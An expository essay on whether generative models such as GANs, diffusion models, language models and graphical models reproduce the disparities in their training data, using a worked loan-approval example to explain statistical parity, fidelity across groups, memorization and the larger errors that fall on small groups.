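# Whether generative models reproduce or amplify the bias of their training data, and what makes a synthetic dataset fair

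## Generative models, synthetic data and the meanings of bias

A generative model is a statistical model that learns a probability distribution from examples and draws new examples from it. The examples may be photographs, sentences, or rows in a table of patients or borrowers. The output is usually called synthetic data, and organisations in healthcare and finance use it where real records are too private or too few. Real records about people often contain disparities, such as one group appearing less often than another or receiving fewer loans. Anyone who trains a generative model on such records needs to know whether the output will reproduce, shrink or enlarge these disparities, and what would make a synthetic dataset fair.

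### From records to a synthetic dataset

Suppose a bank has 10,000 loan applicants, 7,000 in group A and 3,000 in group B. It approved 60% of the applicants in A (4,200 people) and 30% of those in B (900 people). If a record holds only the applicant's group and the decision, four kinds of record are possible, with these shares of the whole:

| | Approved | Refused | Group share |
|---|---|---|---|
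| Group A | 0.42 | 0.28 | 0.70 |
| Group B | 0.09 | 0.21 | 0.30 |
| All applicants | 0.51 | 0.49 | 1.00 |

The four joint shares, 0.42, 0.28, 0.09 and 0.21, form a probability distribution. The training distribution, P, is the distribution from which the records came. The 10,000 records only estimate P, but this example treats the estimate as exact. A four-sided die with those weights can serve as a generator for this table. Each roll produces one artificial applicant, and 10,000 rolls produce a synthetic dataset. The generated distribution, Q, is the distribution of the records a generator produces.

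Most real tables have many more columns, and a photograph contains millions of numbers, so nobody can list the probability of every possible record. *The Principles of Diffusion Models* (Lai, Song and colleagues, 2025) describes the usual alternative, in which a neural network with adjustable parameters defines Q, and training adjusts the parameters to bring Q close to P. A common measure of closeness is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the average of log(P(x)/Q(x)) over records x drawn from P. P is unknown, but it does not depend on the parameters, so minimising the divergence is equivalent to maximising the average of log Q(x). In practice the average is taken over the training records. This is maximum likelihood, which chooses the parameters that make the observed records most probable. The divergence is infinite if Q gives zero probability to a kind of record that occurs under P, so this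 training method heavily penalises a model that leaves a group out altogether.

After the distribution is fitted, the user draws m new records from it, and these are released in place of the n original records, in the notation of *Where to Intervene?* (Angelozzi and Arcolezi, 2026). The numbers m and n need not be equal.

### Four kinds of generator

*Generative Adversarial Nets* (Goodfellow, Pouget-Abadie and colleagues, 2014) introduced generative adversarial networks, or GANs. A GAN consists of two neural networks. The generator turns random noise into artificial records, and the discriminator estimates the probability that a given record is real. Training alternates between improving the discriminator's ability to separate real records from artificial ones and improving the generator's ability to produce records that pass as real. If P is the distribution of real records and Q the distribution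 of generated ones, the best discriminator against a fixed generator outputs P(x)/(P(x) + Q(x)). Goodfellow and colleagues proved that the only optimum is Q = P, where this output is 1/2 for every record. The proof assumes networks of unlimited capacity. In practice, training is unstable, and a generator can map many different noise inputs to the same output. This failure, called mode collapse, leaves part of the data without any synthetic counterpart.

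A diffusion model generates records by removing noise. Its forward process adds a little random noise to a real record at each of many steps: x_t = √(1 − β_t) · x_(t−1) + √β_t · ε, where ε is fresh Gaussian noise and β_t, a number between 0 and 1, sets the amount. After enough steps, nothing of the record remains. A neural network learns the reverse process, which turns a noisier version into a slightly cleaner one. *Generative Models* (2026) treats the forward process as an encoder and the reverse process as a decoder. To make a new record, the user starts from pure noise and applies the network step by step. Diffusion now underlies the leading generators of images, audio and video, according to *Memorization and Generalization in Generative Models* (2026).

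Language models generate text one token at a time, where a token is a word or a piece of one. They are autoregressive models, which Lai and colleagues define by the chain rule of probability. Under this rule, the probability of a sequence is the probability of its first element, times that of the second given the first, and so on. A table row can also be a sequence. For the loan table, a well-fitted model would write "group B" with probability 0.30 and then "refused" with probability 0.70, which gives 0.21 for the row. The user can train the model further on the table or put some example rows in the prompt. *In-Context Bias Propagation in LLM-Based Tabular Data Generation* (2025) examines the second method.

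Probabilistic graphical models break a large table into small ones. They store marginals, which are the frequencies of values in single columns and of combinations of values in small sets of columns, and a graph of which columns depend directly on which others. If the loan table also had an income column, such a model might draw the group first, then an income given the group, then a decision given both. With fifty columns, it would keep only selected links. Angelozzi and Arcolezi test two such generators, AIM and MST. Both add noise to the marginals to obtain differential privacy, a guarantee that one person's record changes the output only slightly. MST won a competition held by the US standards institute NIST, and several earlier benchmarks found that marginal-based models often produce more useful private tables than GANs. Deep networks dominate image and text generation but not table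 generation, where the data may mix columns of categories with columns of amounts.

### Why people use synthetic data

The best-established motive for using synthetic data is privacy. Laws such as the EU's GDPR restrict the sharing of personal records, and sharing synthetic records instead can avoid the resulting delay. In *Synthetic Data*, an explainer commissioned by the Royal Society, Jordon, Houssiau and colleagues (2022) describe an organisation that wants to choose between several outside teams. It lets them all build models on synthetic records, then tests or retrains the best model on the real data. Jordon and colleagues also warn that synthetic data are not private by default, since a generator can memorise training records and reproduce them, and they advise a final evaluation on real data for any tool meant for real use.

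Researchers also use synthetic data when they have too little real data. If they have too few images, they can rotate or crop the ones they have, but they can't do this with rows about borrowers, so they use a generator to produce more. In *Beyond Privacy*, van Breugel and van der Schaar (2023) cite studies in which this augmentation improved predictions, particularly for small subgroups. The gain depends on the quality of the extra rows, and unrealistic ones can do harm. A more recent use is de-biasing, in which an organisation produces one corrected dataset and trains all its models on it instead of correcting each model separately. *FairDiffuseVQVAE* (2026) lists the danger that a model trained on de-biased records may look fair while it operates in a world that is still biased.

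The generator's target depends on how the synthetic data will be used. For a private stand-in for the bank's records, Q should be close to P. For a balanced dataset, half the records might come from group B, although P has 30%. A de-biased version would have approval rates that differ from the bank's. Departing from the training distribution is an error in the first case but intended in the other two, so "biased" is unclear without a stated standard of comparison.

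### What "bias" can refer to

Suresh and Guttag (2019) argue in *A Framework for Understanding Unintended Consequences of Machine Learning* that the phrase "biased data" covers too many problems to help anyone fix them. In discussions of synthetic data, it can refer to the size of the groups, their outcomes, or how accurately the data represent each group. Each meaning needs its own reference distribution to judge the data against, and people have to choose that distribution because a model can't learn it from the records.

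**Unequal group shares.** Group B supplies 30% of the bank's applicants. The table under-represents B if the group makes up 40% of adults in the bank's region, and over-represents it if the group makes up 20%. If the reference is equal shares, B is 20 points short. Suresh and Guttag give an example in which the choice of reference is contentious. In 2018, women were 5% of the chief executives of Fortune 500 companies. Image search results for "CEO" with 5% women would match that workforce but also reinforce a stereotype. Google changed its results to show more women, in effect adopting a different reference. Suresh and Guttag leave the choice to the people affected and other stakeholders, and it is hard to see how data could settle it.

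**Unequal outcomes.** Here the usual reference is a distribution in which group and outcome are unrelated. Statistical parity, also called demographic parity, is the condition that the favourable outcome is equally frequent in every group. For the loan table it would require

P(approved | A) = P(approved | B).

The left side is 0.42/0.70 = 0.60 and the right side is 0.09/0.30 = 0.30, so the table violates the condition. The parity gap, the difference between the two rates, is 0.60 − 0.30 = 0.30. The ratio of the lower rate to the higher is 0.30/0.60 = 0.5. Both numbers are worth reporting, because approval rates of 6% and 3% would have the same ratio but a gap of only 0.03. The bank's ratio is far below 0.8, a threshold from US discrimination law that van Breugel and van der Schaar mention. A disadvantaged group counts as suffering disparate impact when the ratio is below that threshold.

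The definition goes back to *Fairness Through Awareness* (Dwork, Hardt and colleagues, 2011), which framed it for classifiers, or rules that assign people to outcomes. In a dataset, the recorded decision takes the place of the classifier's output. The paper allows for approximate parity, which holds "up to bias ε" if the total variation distance between the two groups' outcome distributions is at most ε. This distance is the largest difference between the probabilities that the two distributions give to the same event. With only two outcomes, it equals the parity gap, here ½(|0.60 − 0.30| + |0.40 − 0.70|) = 0.30.

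Parity can also be stated in terms of who receives the loans. *Unravelling the (In)compatibility of Statistical-Parity and Equalized-Odds* (2026) proves that selection rates are equal exactly when each group's share of the people selected equals its share of the population. Group B is 30% of the applicants but only 900 of the 5,100 successful ones, about 18%; proportional representation would give it 1,530. Neither form of parity considers income or repayment history. *Machine learning fairness notions* (2020) therefore recommends parity where the recorded labels are untrustworthy and calls it misleading where the groups' underlying rates really differ. Other definitions of fairness do use such information.

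**Unequal accuracy.** A generator may represent one group more accurately than another. Suppose a synthetic version of the loan table has approval rates of 59% for group A and 36% for group B, compared with 60% and 30% in the real table. The error is 1 percentage point for A and 6 for B. The reference here is the real distribution within each group, and by that standard the synthetic data represent B less accurately, although the parity gap has shrunk from 0.30 to 0.23. Synthetic data have equal fidelity when they represent every group equally accurately, whatever disparities the real data contain. An exact copy of the bank's table would have equal fidelity and a parity gap of 0.30. Equal accuracy and equal outcomes can therefore conflict, and a single "bias score" would hide the conflict.

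### Where the disparities come from

In Suresh and Guttag's terms, disparities can enter a dataset through how people are selected (representation bias), how facts about them are recorded (measurement bias), or the facts themselves (historical bias).

Sampling bias arises when data collection reaches some people more easily than others. A survey run through a smartphone app, for example, misses many older and poorer people. About 45% of the photographs in ImageNet, a widely used image collection, came from the United States, compared with 1% from China and 2.1% from India. A classifier trained on ImageNet did worse on several categories, such as "bridegroom", in pictures from under-represented countries. Even a faultless sample can leave difficulties, because a group that makes up 5% of the population supplies only 5% of the examples.

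Mislabelling means that the recorded value is wrong. Often a column in the table is a proxy for what the analyst wants to know, and the proxy works differently in different groups. Arrests stand in for crimes, but police arrest more people where they patrol more. A diagnosis stands in for an illness, but doctors miss illnesses more often in women when the symptom is self-reported pain. Random errors tend to average out in a large dataset, but errors that depend on the group do not.

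A dataset can accurately record an unjust world, with a representative sample and correct labels. Calling such data biased requires a moral premise. *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025) identifies this premise as the assumption that the groups would otherwise be equal, without which a recorded difference does not count as historical bias. Someone who thinks the records fairly reflect real differences will see the same data as legitimate grounds for unequal treatment.

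Different sources of bias need different remedies. Suresh and Guttag imagine an engineer whose smile detector misses too many women's smiles because its training data include too few women. She collects more pictures of women, and the detector improves. Her colleague has a model that rates female job candidates too low, so he collects more records of women. His model doesn't improve, because the human assessors who supplied the ratings marked women down in the new records as well as the old ones.

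Any of these histories could have produced the loan table. The bank may have kept files from only one branch, while applicants from group B did better elsewhere. Clerks may have entered some of B's approvals as refusals. Or the files may be complete and correct, and loan officers turned down people in B whom they would have accepted in A. In that last case, the column accurately records what the bank decided but not who deserved a loan, so whether it contains mislabelling depends on what the analyst uses it for. The joint shares are 0.42, 0.28, 0.09 and 0.21 in every version, and a generator trained on the table has only those shares to learn from.

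## Why a perfectly fitted generator copies the bias in its data

For the loan table, the likelihood is highest when the generator gives the four kinds of record probabilities of 0.42, 0.28, 0.09 and 0.21. This generator is ideal, meaning that its output distribution equals the training distribution exactly (Q = P). Its artificial applicants have approval rates of 60% in group A and 30% in group B, the same as the bank's, so the output has the bank's full parity gap of 0.30.

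### From the training objective to the parity gap

Written as a sum, the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence that training minimises is

KL(P‖Q) = Σ P(x) log(P(x)/Q(x)),

where the sum runs over every kind of record x that occurs under P, and log is the natural logarithm. For any positive number u, log u ≤ u − 1, with equality only at u = 1. Setting u = Q(x)/P(x) gives

−KL(P‖Q) = Σ P(x) log(Q(x)/P(x)) ≤ Σ (Q(x) − P(x)) ≤ 0.

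The last step holds because the P(x) add up to 1 and the Q(x) add up to at most 1. The divergence is therefore never negative, and it is zero only if Q(x) = P(x) for every x.

Group shares and parity gaps depend on nothing but the distribution. Group B's share of the output is Q(B, approved) + Q(B, refused), and the parity gap is

gap(Q) = Q(A, approved)/Q(A) − Q(B, approved)/Q(B).

If Q = P, every number on the right equals the corresponding number in the bank's data, so the gap is the same. The same is true of anything else an analyst could compute from the distribution. If postcode is associated with group membership in the bank's files, it is also associated with it in the synthetic files, and a model trained on them can use postcode as a proxy for group.

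A fairer table would fit the records worse, and maximum likelihood has no term that could offset the loss. Suppose a generator keeps the group shares and the overall approval rate of 51% but approves 51% of each group. Its four probabilities are 0.357, 0.343, 0.153 and 0.147. Of all the distributions that satisfy statistical parity, this one has the smallest divergence from P, an average of 0.0386 per record. Over 10,000 records the log-likelihood falls by 386, which makes the bank's records more than 10^167 times less probable under the fair distribution than under P.

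The ideal generator's distribution copies the bias exactly, but any one synthetic dataset copies it only approximately, because its records are random draws. Chance is about as likely to widen the parity gap as to narrow it. In a release of 10,000 records, the gap has a standard deviation of about 0.01, so it will usually lie between 0.28 and 0.32. In a release of 500 records, the standard deviation is about 0.046.

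*Heterogeneity and Subgrouping in Modern Statistics and AI* (2026) treats it as settled that faithful generation from biased data reproduces the bias and any under-representation. In *Disparate Impact in Synthetic Data Generation*, Andrey, Le Bars and colleagues (2026) ask whether synthetic data serve some groups less accurately than others. They observe that no group is worse served, in expectation, when the synthetic and real distributions are identical.

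An experiment on real data agrees closely. In *Strong statistical parity through fair synthetic data*, Krchova, Platzer and Tiwald (2023) used a commercial generator made by their employer, Mostly AI. In one of their datasets, Adult, which covers 48,842 people, 30% of the men and 11% of the women have high incomes. In the other, from a Dutch census, 63% of the men and 33% of the women hold prestigious jobs. They trained the same classifiers on real records and on synthetic records generated without any fairness correction. They then measured the parity gap in the classifiers' predictions for real people left out of training, averaged over 101 decision thresholds. For the classifier CatBoost, the gap on Adult was 0.194 after training on real data and 0.197 after training on synthetic data. On the Dutch data, it was 0.292 and 0.293. Across four kinds of classifier and both datasets, the gaps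 from real and synthetic training data never differed by more than 0.003. The test is indirect because it measures predictions instead of the synthetic table itself. Men and women are also both large groups, which makes the generator's task easier.

### GANs, diffusion models and language models

Maximum likelihood is only one way to train a generator, so the argument needs checking for the others.

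For language models it carries over directly, because training on the next token is maximum likelihood. When a model writes the group first and the decision second, the divergence splits into two parts:

KL(P‖Q) = KL(group) + Σ P(a) · KL(decision, given group a).

No term can be negative, so the total is zero only if the model matches the group shares in the data and the approval rate within each group. A surplus of approvals in one group can't make up for a shortage in the other.

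A GAN has no likelihood in its objective. Goodfellow and colleagues worked out what its generator minimises when it faces the best possible discriminator:

−log 4 + 2 · JSD(P, Q).

The Jensen–Shannon divergence (JSD) is the average of two KL divergences, one from P and one from Q, each measured to the halfway distribution (P + Q)/2. Like KL divergence, it is zero only when Q = P. The loan table shows why a fairer generator would not stay that way under this kind of training. Suppose the generator approves 51% of both groups. Given an approved applicant from group B, the best discriminator assigns a probability of 0.09/(0.09 + 0.153) = 0.37 to the record being real. For a refused applicant from B, the probability is 0.21/(0.21 + 0.147) = 0.59. The discriminator can now do better than chance by classifying group B approvals as generated. The generator's next updates will reduce those approvals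 until the rate reaches 30%, where it matches the real data and no longer helps the discriminator.

Diffusion models learn a score, the direction in which a noisy record should change for its log-probability to rise fastest. In *Maximum Likelihood Training of Score-Based Diffusion Models*, Song, Murray and colleagues (2021) connect errors in the score to errors in the output. Under mild regularity conditions they prove that

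KL(P‖Q) ≤ J + KL(P_T‖π).

Here J is the network's squared error in estimating the score, summed over all noise levels with a particular weighting. P_T is the distribution of the real records after the forward process has added all its noise, and π is the pure noise from which generation starts. If the network estimates the score exactly and the forward process leaves only pure noise, so that P_T = π, both terms on the right are zero and Q = P. Many diffusion models are trained with other weightings, which do not give this bound, but an exact score estimate makes the error zero under any weighting.

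Zheng and Lan (2026) explain the same limit intuitively in *Rethinking the Diffusion Model from a Langevin Perspective*. Adding a small step of noise and then removing a small step exactly changes individual records but not their distribution. A full run of the reverse process therefore restores the distribution the forward process started from, including its disparities. They also show that flow matching, a newer training method that moves noise to data along straight lines, is equivalent to the older diffusion objectives under maximum likelihood.

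### When the fit is only nearly perfect

Real generators miss Q = P by some margin. A bound on the total variation distance shows how much that margin can change a group's outcomes. If the distance between P and Q is at most e, no event's probability differs by more than e between them. Group a's share of the output can therefore move by at most e. Its rate of favourable outcomes can move by at most

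e / P(a).

To prove this, write r for the group's approval rate under P and s for its rate under Q. Let d₁ be the change in the joint share of approved members, Q(a, approved) − P(a, approved), and let d₀ be the corresponding change for refused members. Since Q(a, approved) = s · Q(a),

P(a)(s − r) = s · P(a) − P(a, approved)
= s · P(a) − s · Q(a) + d₁
= −s(d₁ + d₀) + d₁
= (1 − s) · d₁ + s · (−d₀).

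The last line is a weighted average of d₁ and −d₀, with weights 1 − s and s. Both d₁ and −d₀ have absolute value at most e, so their average does too. Dividing by P(a) gives the bound.

With e = 0.01, the limits depend heavily on the size of the group:

| Group's share of P | Largest possible change in its approval rate |
|---|---|
| 70% (group A) | 0.014 |
| 30% (group B) | 0.033 |
| 5% | 0.20 |
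| 1% | 1.00 |

An error of this size can reach the limit for group B. If a generator shifts one percentage point of probability from approved to refused applicants in B, their joint shares become 0.08 and 0.22. B's approval rate falls from 30% to 26.7%, and the parity gap grows from 0.30 to 0.333. A shift in the other direction shrinks the gap to 0.267. When both groups are large, a nearly perfect generator therefore reproduces the disparity almost exactly.

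For a group that makes up 1% of the records, the bound is 0.01/0.01 = 1, which rules out nothing. If the bank had approved everyone in that group, a generator could produce records in which they were all refused, or omit the group entirely, and still be within 0.01 of P.

The KL divergence does not close this gap in the guarantee. It rules out omitting the group entirely, but it penalizes shrinking the group only slightly. Cutting a 1% group to 0.1% of the output, with everything else kept in proportion, produces a divergence of only 0.014, less than half of what removing the parity gap from the loan table produces. Pinsker's inequality states that the total variation distance is at most √(KL/2). To guarantee e = 0.01 through this inequality, training would have to bring the divergence down to 0.0002.

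A better guarantee for small groups requires a separate error measure for each group. *Synthetic Data Augmentation for Fairness under Data Imbalance* (Ma, Zhang and Zhang, 2026) defines one for each combination of group and outcome, using the total variation distance between real and synthetic records within that combination. When the distance is measured over a group's own distribution, an error of 0.01 limits the change in the group's approval rate to 0.01, whatever its size, which a single score for the whole dataset does not guarantee. The errors real generators make in small groups depend on the amount of data, the model and any privacy noise.

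### Matching the population or matching the sample

We have so far treated P as known. In practice we have only n records, and training maximises their average log-probability. If the model is flexible enough, the best-fitting distribution gives each training record a probability of 1/n and everything else zero. This makes little difference in the two-column loan table, because at least 900 applicants share each kind of record. But in a table with fifty columns, or a collection of photographs, nearly every record is unique, so the best-fitting model returns training records at random.

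"Perfect fit" can therefore refer to two ideals. In the population ideal, Q equals P, the distribution behind the sample, and the generator can produce people who were never in the files. In the sample ideal, Q equals the distribution of the n training records, so the generator can only reproduce those records. "Population" means whatever process supplied the records. If the bank kept files from only one branch, P describes that branch, and a generator that matches P exactly still reproduces the selection.

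Diffusion theory gives an exact description of the sample ideal. In *An analytic theory of creativity in convolutional diffusion models*, Kamb and Ganguli (2024) write out the score that is optimal for a finite set of training records x₁, …, xₙ:

score(x) = Σ W_i(x) · (√ᾱ · x_i − x)/(1 − ᾱ).

The number ᾱ is 1 when there is no noise and 0 when the record is pure noise. W_i(x) is the probability that the noisy record x started out as training record i. Each term pulls x towards one training record, shrunk by the factor √ᾱ, and the pull is stronger the more likely it is that x came from that record.

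Suppose the training data consists of two records, −1 and +1, and the noisy value is 0.2. The probability that this value came from +1 is 64% when the noise variance 1 − ᾱ is 0.5, and 98% when the variance is 0.1. As the variance falls, denoising also moves the value closer to +1, which raises the probability further. This feedback continues until the value lands on a single training record.

A perfectly fitted generator reproduces its training examples. Levine and Weiss write in *Diffusion Models, Denoiser Architecture and Creativity* (2026) that the output collapses into a uniform distribution over the training set. *Generalization, memorization, and overfitting for diffusion models* (2026) likens the process to retrieving the nearest neighbour from the training data. The textbook *Principles and Practice of Deep Representation Learning* (2026) compares the optimal model to a simple database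 and reports that a diffusion model trained on 6,000 images produced almost pixel-perfect copies of them. Such output does not protect privacy, and its group shares and parity gap are exactly those of the training sample.

Most working diffusion models produce new images, so something must stop them from fitting the training sample perfectly. Kamb and Ganguli attribute this to the network's design. A convolutional network computes each pixel only from the neighbourhood around it and applies the same rule at every position. These two restrictions prevent it from representing the optimal score, so it assembles new images from patches of different training images. A formula based on the restrictions predicted the individual outputs of trained networks with a median r² of about 0.95, where 1 is a perfect prediction.

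Training time also affects whether a network copies its training data. In *Why Diffusion Models Don't Memorize*, Bonnaire, Urfin and colleagues (2025) trained networks on between 128 and 32,768 small photographs of faces. Good images appeared after about 100,000 training steps, regardless of the number of photographs. Copying began later, after roughly 300 steps for each photograph in the training set. With 10,000 photographs, the network makes good images without copying from about 100,000 to 3 million steps, and its score stays close to the population's score during this period.

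In *An exact information theory of generalization phase transitions in Bayesian diffusion models*, Hunt, Kamb and Ganguli (2026) derive a more general condition for copying in models that compute each pixel from only part of the noisy image. These models copy when that part carries more information about the training data than the logarithm of the number of training records. Below this threshold, it doesn't carry enough information to identify one record. They also trained networks on two sets of images with no overlap, then generated images from the same starting noise with both. Early in training, the outputs were nearly identical, which would be impossible if each network were copying its own set.

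Two networks can agree without either having reached P, since their shared design could lead both to the same error. Levine and Weiss tested the effect of design by training variants of one standard network on the same 1,000 faces. With four pooling layers, which let each pixel draw on a large part of the image, the network mostly copied the training set. With three it produced new and fairly realistic faces, and with two it produced distorted ones. Levine and Weiss conclude that a diffusion model succeeds only if its network's built-in tendencies suit the data.

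In terms of bias, the two ideals differ only by sampling error. Suppose the bank had only 100 applicants, 30 of them in group B. It would expect to approve nine of those 30 but might have approved 12 by chance. The sample ideal would then keep B's approval rate at 40%, even in a million synthetic records. The population ideal would return 30%, though no method can reliably recover that figure from 30 people. With 3,000 people in group B, the sample's approval rate has a standard deviation of only 0.8 percentage points around the population's, so the two ideals nearly agree. Both retain the disparity. A network that falls between them may generate new faces or borrowers, but this novelty is unrelated to statistical parity.

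### Could a good model correct its data?

A generator that perfectly fits thousands of applications reproduces B's refusals, even though they are out of line with the applicants' incomes. A more powerful model would not correct them. People sometimes spot errors in a file because an entry doesn't fit with the rest, but a generator is fitted to match the data, including its errors.

A thought experiment shows what stands in the way. Imagine two worlds in which the bank's clerks behave differently:

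| Applicants in group B | World 1: accurate recording | World 2: distorted recording |
|---|---|---|
| Approved by the bank | 900 | 1,800 |
| Approvals entered as refusals | 0 | 900 |
| Approvals in the table | 900 | 900 |
| Refusals in the table | 2,100 | 2,100 |

In world 1, the bank approved 30% of group B. In world 2, it approved 60%, the same rate as for group A, but clerks recorded half of group B's approvals as refusals. Group A's records are accurate in both worlds. The table and P are therefore the same in both worlds.

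A training algorithm takes in only the records and perhaps some random numbers. P is the same in both worlds, so apart from chance the algorithm produces the same generator in both. If this generator approves a fraction s of group B, its error is |s − 0.30| in world 1 and |s − 0.60| in world 2. The two errors add up to at least 0.30, so at least one of them is 15 percentage points or more. A larger network or more records of the same kind would not lower that minimum. A generator that raises B's rate to 60% to correct the data in world 2 would falsify them in world 1.

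More columns don't help either. Let p(x) be the recorded approval rate for people in group B with characteristics x, which may include income, job and repayment history. For any higher rate t(x), the bank could really have approved people at that rate while clerks recorded each approval as a refusal with probability 1 − p(x)/t(x). The recorded rate would still be t(x) · p(x)/t(x) = p(x). Distorted recording could therefore have produced any table. Lost files create the same ambiguity for group shares. If the bank had thrown away half of B's applications at random, B's true share would be 6,000 out of 13,000, or 46%, but the table would still show 30%.

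A person who spots an error in a file relies on an assumption, for instance that mistakes are rare or that people with similar incomes get similar decisions. A model can have such assumptions built in, and they may well remove scattered random errors, but they can't establish whether a systematic difference between groups came from the clerks or from the bank.

Evidence from outside the table can show whether the recorded decisions are wrong, which even a million more rows from the same clerks could not. In world 2, 900 of the 2,100 recorded refusals in group B are really approvals. If an auditor checked a random 20 of the 2,100 against the original letters, the chance of finding no mistake would be less than one in 70,000.

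Kulynych, Stadler and colleagues (2026), in *Should I use Synthetic Data for That?*, reach a similar conclusion for data augmentation. They consider a developer whose records come from one distribution but whose model must work on another, such as a population with more members of an under-represented group. If the developer trains a generator on those records, the synthetic data inherit the difference between the two distributions, may amplify it, and add no information about the target distribution. The extra data can still regularise the model, smoothing its decisions and making it less sensitive to quirks of the sample. In the studies the paper cites, this brought at most modest gains over simple methods such as duplicating records from the smaller group.

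They direct this criticism partly at van Breugel and van der Schaar, who present synthetic data as a way to improve predictions for under-represented groups. The disagreement is narrower than it looks, because smoothing may improve predictions for a small group if the available records are representative of it, while adding more records modelled on unrepresentative ones repeats the fault. We can't tell from reports of better accuracy on data from the original source which case applies.

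In the successful example from Kulynych and colleagues' analysis, Ktena and colleagues trained diffusion models for medical images on external collections, including unlabelled images from the places where the diagnostic model would be used. Classifiers trained on a mixture of real and synthetic images then performed more evenly across demographic groups and did better at new clinical sites. A pretrained language model asked to produce table rows is also an outside source, because it was trained on text far beyond the bank's files. If its rows show a smaller gap than the bank's, the difference comes from that other text, whose biases may also carry over.

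The developer also needs outside information to check whether a correction has worked, namely test records from the target population. A shortage of such records is often the reason for using synthetic data. Kulynych and colleagues suggest that testing is still possible when a few hundred representative records are available, which is too few for training but enough for a test. A small reference dataset of this kind can also guide the generator.

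Even in world 1, where the table is accurate, a user may want synthetic data with statistical parity, meaning that both groups have the same approval rate. The user must then also choose a reference distribution. Van Breugel and van der Schaar's overview of uses for synthetic data lists a fairness notion as an input alongside the data. *DECAF* (van Breugel, Kyono and colleagues, 2021) describes a GAN that takes such an input and generates each column from the columns that cause it. The paper proves that, with enough capacity and the correct causal graph, this GAN converges to the training distribution. The GAN becomes fair only when the user picks a definition of fairness and removes the links in the graph that violate it.

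Changing the mix of groups is a simpler choice of the same kind, and it can help without new facts about anyone. Ma and colleagues study equal opportunity, which requires that people who merit a favourable prediction receive one equally often in every group. A classifier trained on imbalanced data mainly fits the larger group and can miss deserving people in the smaller one. Adding synthetic records until every combination of group and outcome is equally large gives the smaller group more weight, and Ma and colleagues prove that this narrows the gap between groups under stated conditions. The generator supplies the extra records, but the user chooses the equal mix. The proof also assumes that the recorded outcomes are correct. In world 2, the 900 wrongly recorded refusals would therefore count as people who did not merit approval, in both training and testing.

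## How limited data, limited models and privacy noise distort small groups

The two-column loan table is easy to fit, but most generators have to handle dozens of columns and groups with only a few records. Their errors tend to be largest in those groups, though they do not always make a disparity worse.

### Too few records

Suppose a group makes up 0.1% of a hospital's patients, and the hospital trains a generator on 1,000 randomly chosen records. Each record comes from outside the group with probability 0.999, so the chance that all of them do is

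0.999^1000 ≈ 0.37.

In more than a third of such samples, the generator has no example of the group to learn from. Reducing that chance to 1% would take a sample of about 4,600 records. The synthetic dataset is a second random draw, so it can miss the group even when the sample included it. If the generator learns the sample's shares exactly and the hospital releases 1,000 synthetic records, the group will be missing from the release 53% of the time.

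Groups this small are common once an analyst combines characteristics. If sex, ethnicity and age are unrelated, women (50%) from one ethnic minority (5%) in a narrow age band (4%) make up 0.1% of the patients.

Random sampling preserves a small group's share on average. The expected share is still 0.1%, because samples that include the group have an average share of 0.16%, which offsets the samples that miss it. But chance can produce a disparity in outcomes even when the true rates are equal. Suppose a bank approves each applicant with probability one half, in a group of 3,000 and in a group of 30. The approval rate among the 30 has a standard deviation of 9 percentage points. The gap between the two groups' recorded approval rates will therefore be about 7 points on average, and it is equally likely to favour either group. A generator that fits the records closely will copy this gap.

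### Models too simple for one group

Some models can't represent the real pattern however many records they are trained on. The generator MST keeps only links between columns that form a tree, so with three columns it can keep two of the three possible links. For example, the loan table could have a third column for income, with high incomes for 80% of group A and 40% of group B. The table below shows two banks. Bank 1 approves people from B less often than people from A at each income level. Bank 2 applies a lower standard to B, so both groups have the same overall approval rate.

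| | Approved, high income | Approved, low income | Real approval rate | Rate from the tree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bank 1, group A | 65% | 40% | 60% | 55% |
| Bank 1, group B | 45% | 20% | 30% | 42% |
| Bank 2, group A | 70% | 20% | 60% | 65% |
| Bank 2, group B | 90% | 40% | 60% | 48% |

At both banks, the link between group and decision is the weakest of the three, so a tree that keeps the two strongest links drops it. The model then gives everyone with the same income the same chance of approval. This shrinks bank 1's parity gap from 0.30 to 0.13 but creates a gap of 0.17 at bank 2, where the real records have none. If both groups had the same incomes, dropping the link would erase bank 1's gap.

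Andrey and colleagues use "approximation error" for the error that arises when the true distribution lies outside the set the model can represent. Estimation error can occur even when the model could represent the true distribution. It comes from too few records, noise added for privacy, and search procedures that choose the wrong links between columns. Either error can be larger for one group than for another. A small group has fewer records to average over, and a group whose columns depend on each other in more complicated ways needs a more flexible model.

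To separate the two kinds of error, they drew samples of 40,000 records from artificial populations whose structure they knew. Each population had six yes-or-no columns, one of which marked the group. In the first setting, groups 0 and 1 were equally large and no column depended directly on more than two others. In the second, group 1 made up only 10% of the population. In the third, the groups were equal in size, but one of group 1's columns depended on three others. The fourth combined both disadvantages. For each setting, they drew ten populations with random probabilities. They then measured the total variation distance between real and synthetic records within each group and compared the two distances.

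All the generators they tested are graphical models. Besides MST, they used PrivBayes, in which each column depends on a limited set of "parent" columns, and AIM, which builds its network from combinations of up to three columns. They also ran versions without privacy noise, including GreedyBayes, which closely resembles PrivBayes and has a fixed limit on the number of parents.

When group 1 was small, all of these generators represented it less accurately than group 0. Even a version of PrivBayes with very little noise did so, though its errors in the two groups never differed by more than 0.01. When the groups were the same size but group 1 was more complex, MST almost always represented group 1 less accurately. So did GreedyBayes with a limit of two parents, which could represent group 0 but not group 1.

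AIM without noise treated the groups alike when they differed only in complexity, but complexity increased group 1's disadvantage when that group was also small. Andrey and colleagues suggest that AIM chose links that suited the majority and were too simple for the minority.

They found the same pattern in nearly 490,000 records from the American Community Survey, a US census survey. The records cover five states and include about ten white people for every Black person. As a simple remedy, they also tried fitting a separate model to each group and drawing from the models in the right proportions. The table gives the average error for pairs of columns, in percentage points, without privacy noise and with GreedyBayes limited to four parents.

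| Generator | White men | White women | Black men | Black women |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MST, one model | 7.55 | 6.94 | 16.04 | 16.39 |
| MST, separate models | 4.81 | 5.00 | 6.91 | 6.32 |
| GreedyBayes, one model | 3.25 | 3.42 | 10.06 | 10.03 |
| GreedyBayes, separate models | 1.48 | 1.29 | 4.01 | 2.83 |
| AIM, one model | 3.17 | 3.48 | 12.03 | 11.21 |
| AIM, separate models | 1.55 | 1.72 | 2.98 | 3.16 |

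With a single model, the errors for Black people were two to four times those for white people. Even in single columns, MST's frequencies were off by an average of 9.2 points for Black men and 3.0 for white men. This is probably because its tree links ethnicity directly to only a few columns, and in the others Black people's values drift towards those of the white majority. Separate models can't mix the groups this way, and they cut the two errors to 0.85 and 0.24 points.

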